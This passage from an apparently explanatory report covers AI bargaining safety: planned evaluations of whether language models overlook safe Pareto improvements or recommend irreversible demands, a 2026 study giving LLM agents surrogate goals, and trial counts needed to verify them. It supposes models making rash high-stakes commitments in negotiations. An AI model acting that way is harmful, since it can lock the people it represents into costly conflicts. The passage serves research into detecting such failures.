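Only the renegotiable option lets the parties replace agreed terms. A low breach rate in the other experiments would therefore be weak evidence of whether the same agents would agree to cancel a deal. A model strictly instructed never to break a contract first could still accept every offer to amend it.

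Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) raise the further question of whether models would agree beforehand to a limited kind of reopening. DiGiovanni plans tests of this for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Some would examine behaviour, such as whether a model recommends an irreversible demand, including when a user asks for one, or overlooks an SPI that would clearly help. Others would examine reasoning, such as whether a model misidentifies which changes count as SPIs, is overconfident on questions that experts dispute, or makes a high-stakes commitment without using its available time and tools to look for alternatives. The tests would start with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that give instructions to other agents.

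A model may have a sound reason to reject an SPI, for example that its opponent will demand more from anyone who accepts one. DiGiovanni therefore wants to count only unambiguous errors, and thinks these may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations. It is also unclear whether evidence from current systems will apply to later ones.

These tests appear to have no published results as of early October 2026. The agenda links to one preliminary example, DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), which describes a workflow for the tests, next steps after some first attempts, and a rough view of which failures are clear enough to count. For now, the only evidence on how well models reason about SPIs is DiGiovanni's informal impression that they mostly do it poorly.

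*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) addresses a related question. It compares several methods of giving language models surrogate goals, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and describes itself as, to its authors' knowledge, the first experimental work in the area. It gives models surrogate goals deliberately, whereas DiGiovanni's tests would check whether a model looks for one unprompted.

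It is also hard to show that a surrogate goal works. In the earlier example of the data centre and the archive, the surrogate goal would stop working if the successor's rate of giving in to threats against the archive fell even one percentage point below 70%, and the actual margin is slightly smaller than that. By a standard statistical calculation, an experiment would need roughly 40,000 trials with each threat to have a good chance of detecting a gap that small. If the threatener lost 1 instead of 4 by deleting the archive, the surrogate goal would still work if the successor gave in only about 66% of the time, and a little over 2,000 trials with each threat would be enough.
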